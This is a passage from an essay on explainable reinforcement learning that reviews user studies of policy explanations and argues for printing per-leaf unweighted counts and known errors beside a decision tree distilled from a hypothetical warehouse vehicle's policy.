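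Readers' own impressions can't replace such tests. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals, one of which was to lose a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal using four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations, and between 22.5% and 34.9% of the time with the other three kinds. They were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they felt they understood an explanation. When they saw only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although both were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is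 trying to stay alive. If so, readers may also be too willing to believe that a dangerous vehicle is safe.

People's preferences are no better as a measure. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write summaries from 50 recorded episodes per agent. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but they were not significantly better at recognising the agent from the text than from the clips.

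Correcting mistakes can also help people remember a policy. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people watched a robot take wrong routes and corrected them to match its real policy. The findings suggest that combining this exercise with explaining one's reasoning aloud improves retention. The method could suit operators who need to remember an unusual rule for months, as long as the training material clearly separates invented errors from the robot's own.

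### Following a tree is not the same as knowing the teacher

Qian and colleagues tested whether people can read an extracted tree. They gave 50 participants the tree for one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents and four game states, and asked which action the tree would output for each state. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

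Answers counted as correct if they matched the tree, even if the teacher would have acted differently, so the test measures whether people can follow a series of yes-or-no questions. Readers of the single-leaf tree from another of the agents would score perfectly without learning how that agent reacts to ghosts. Readers of the larger tree may not learn much about ghosts either, because its questions are about numbered features whose meaning is unknown. It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The printed one begins with feature 13, but the published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12.

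The trust rating was collected without a comparison group or a faulty tree, so a high rating could reflect either good judgement or gullibility. A more useful experiment would give half the readers a tree missing a rule for dangerous states, ask everyone what the teacher does in staged high-stakes states, and check whether the readers with the faulty tree trust it less.

### Generated text inherits the gaps

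Each of Zhang and colleagues' written explanations covers one state. A language model writes it from the questions and answers that lead to that state's leaf in the tree. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict the next move of a simulated search-and-rescue agent. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and the results did not differ significantly from those with explanations by a human expert.

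The path helps by correcting the language model's assumptions. GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent would rescue victims as soon as possible. In ambiguous situations where the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 identified this strategy in 90% of cases with the path and in none without it. This suggests that when the tree lacks a rule, the language model is likely to describe the behaviour it would expect. For example, if the warehouse tree has one rule for all people, its path for a crouching person leads to "brake", and the language model will probably write that the vehicle stops to avoid hitting somebody, even though the real vehicle drives on.

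Readers are unlikely to catch this. Participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements, and some accepted explanations they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because those explanations might fit another policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that false statements have to be prevented at the source. Omissions come from the tree and the data behind it, so they have to be prevented there.

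The generated text can also misstate what the tree's numbers mean. The explanation of Qian and colleagues' tree presents a leaf's purity, the share of its records that show the leaf's action, as the agent's certainty. But an agent that only slightly prefers an action and always takes it would produce as pure a leaf as one that strongly prefers it.

### What to print beside the policy

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set of critical states as a restricted view of an agent's abilities. Readers need to know what restricted the view, so the page with the tree should name the measure and threshold that defined high-stakes states, and give the number of records from ordinary runs, student runs and staged situations. It should also give the weighting formula, the source of the Q-values and the number of records with little or no weight. If the engineer shows only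 part of the tree, the page should list the high-stakes leaves left out.

Each leaf also needs its own figures. Suppose the warehouse tree has two leaves, and the 100 person records come from ten encounters with standing people and one with two crouching people.

| Rule | Teacher records | Encounters with people | Teacher took this action | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person ahead: drive on | 99,900 | 0 | 100% | None found |
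| Person ahead: brake | 100 | 11 | 98% | Drives on when people crouch |

These counts have to be unweighted. If VIPER gives the crouching records zero weight, the weighted purity of the second leaf is 100%, and neither the figures nor the tree shows the teacher's most serious fault. The number of encounters matters because 98 braking records look like strong evidence, but ten encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

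The page should list the teacher's known errors first, so that a reader with little time sees them. Each entry should give the situation, how often it occurs, the teacher's action and the correct action by an outside standard. Cases where the tree misdescribes the teacher should go in a separate list, because fixing them requires a better tree, while the teacher's own errors may be a reason to stop the vehicle. Expected dangers with no records should also have entries, such as "Person carrying a large box: never tested".
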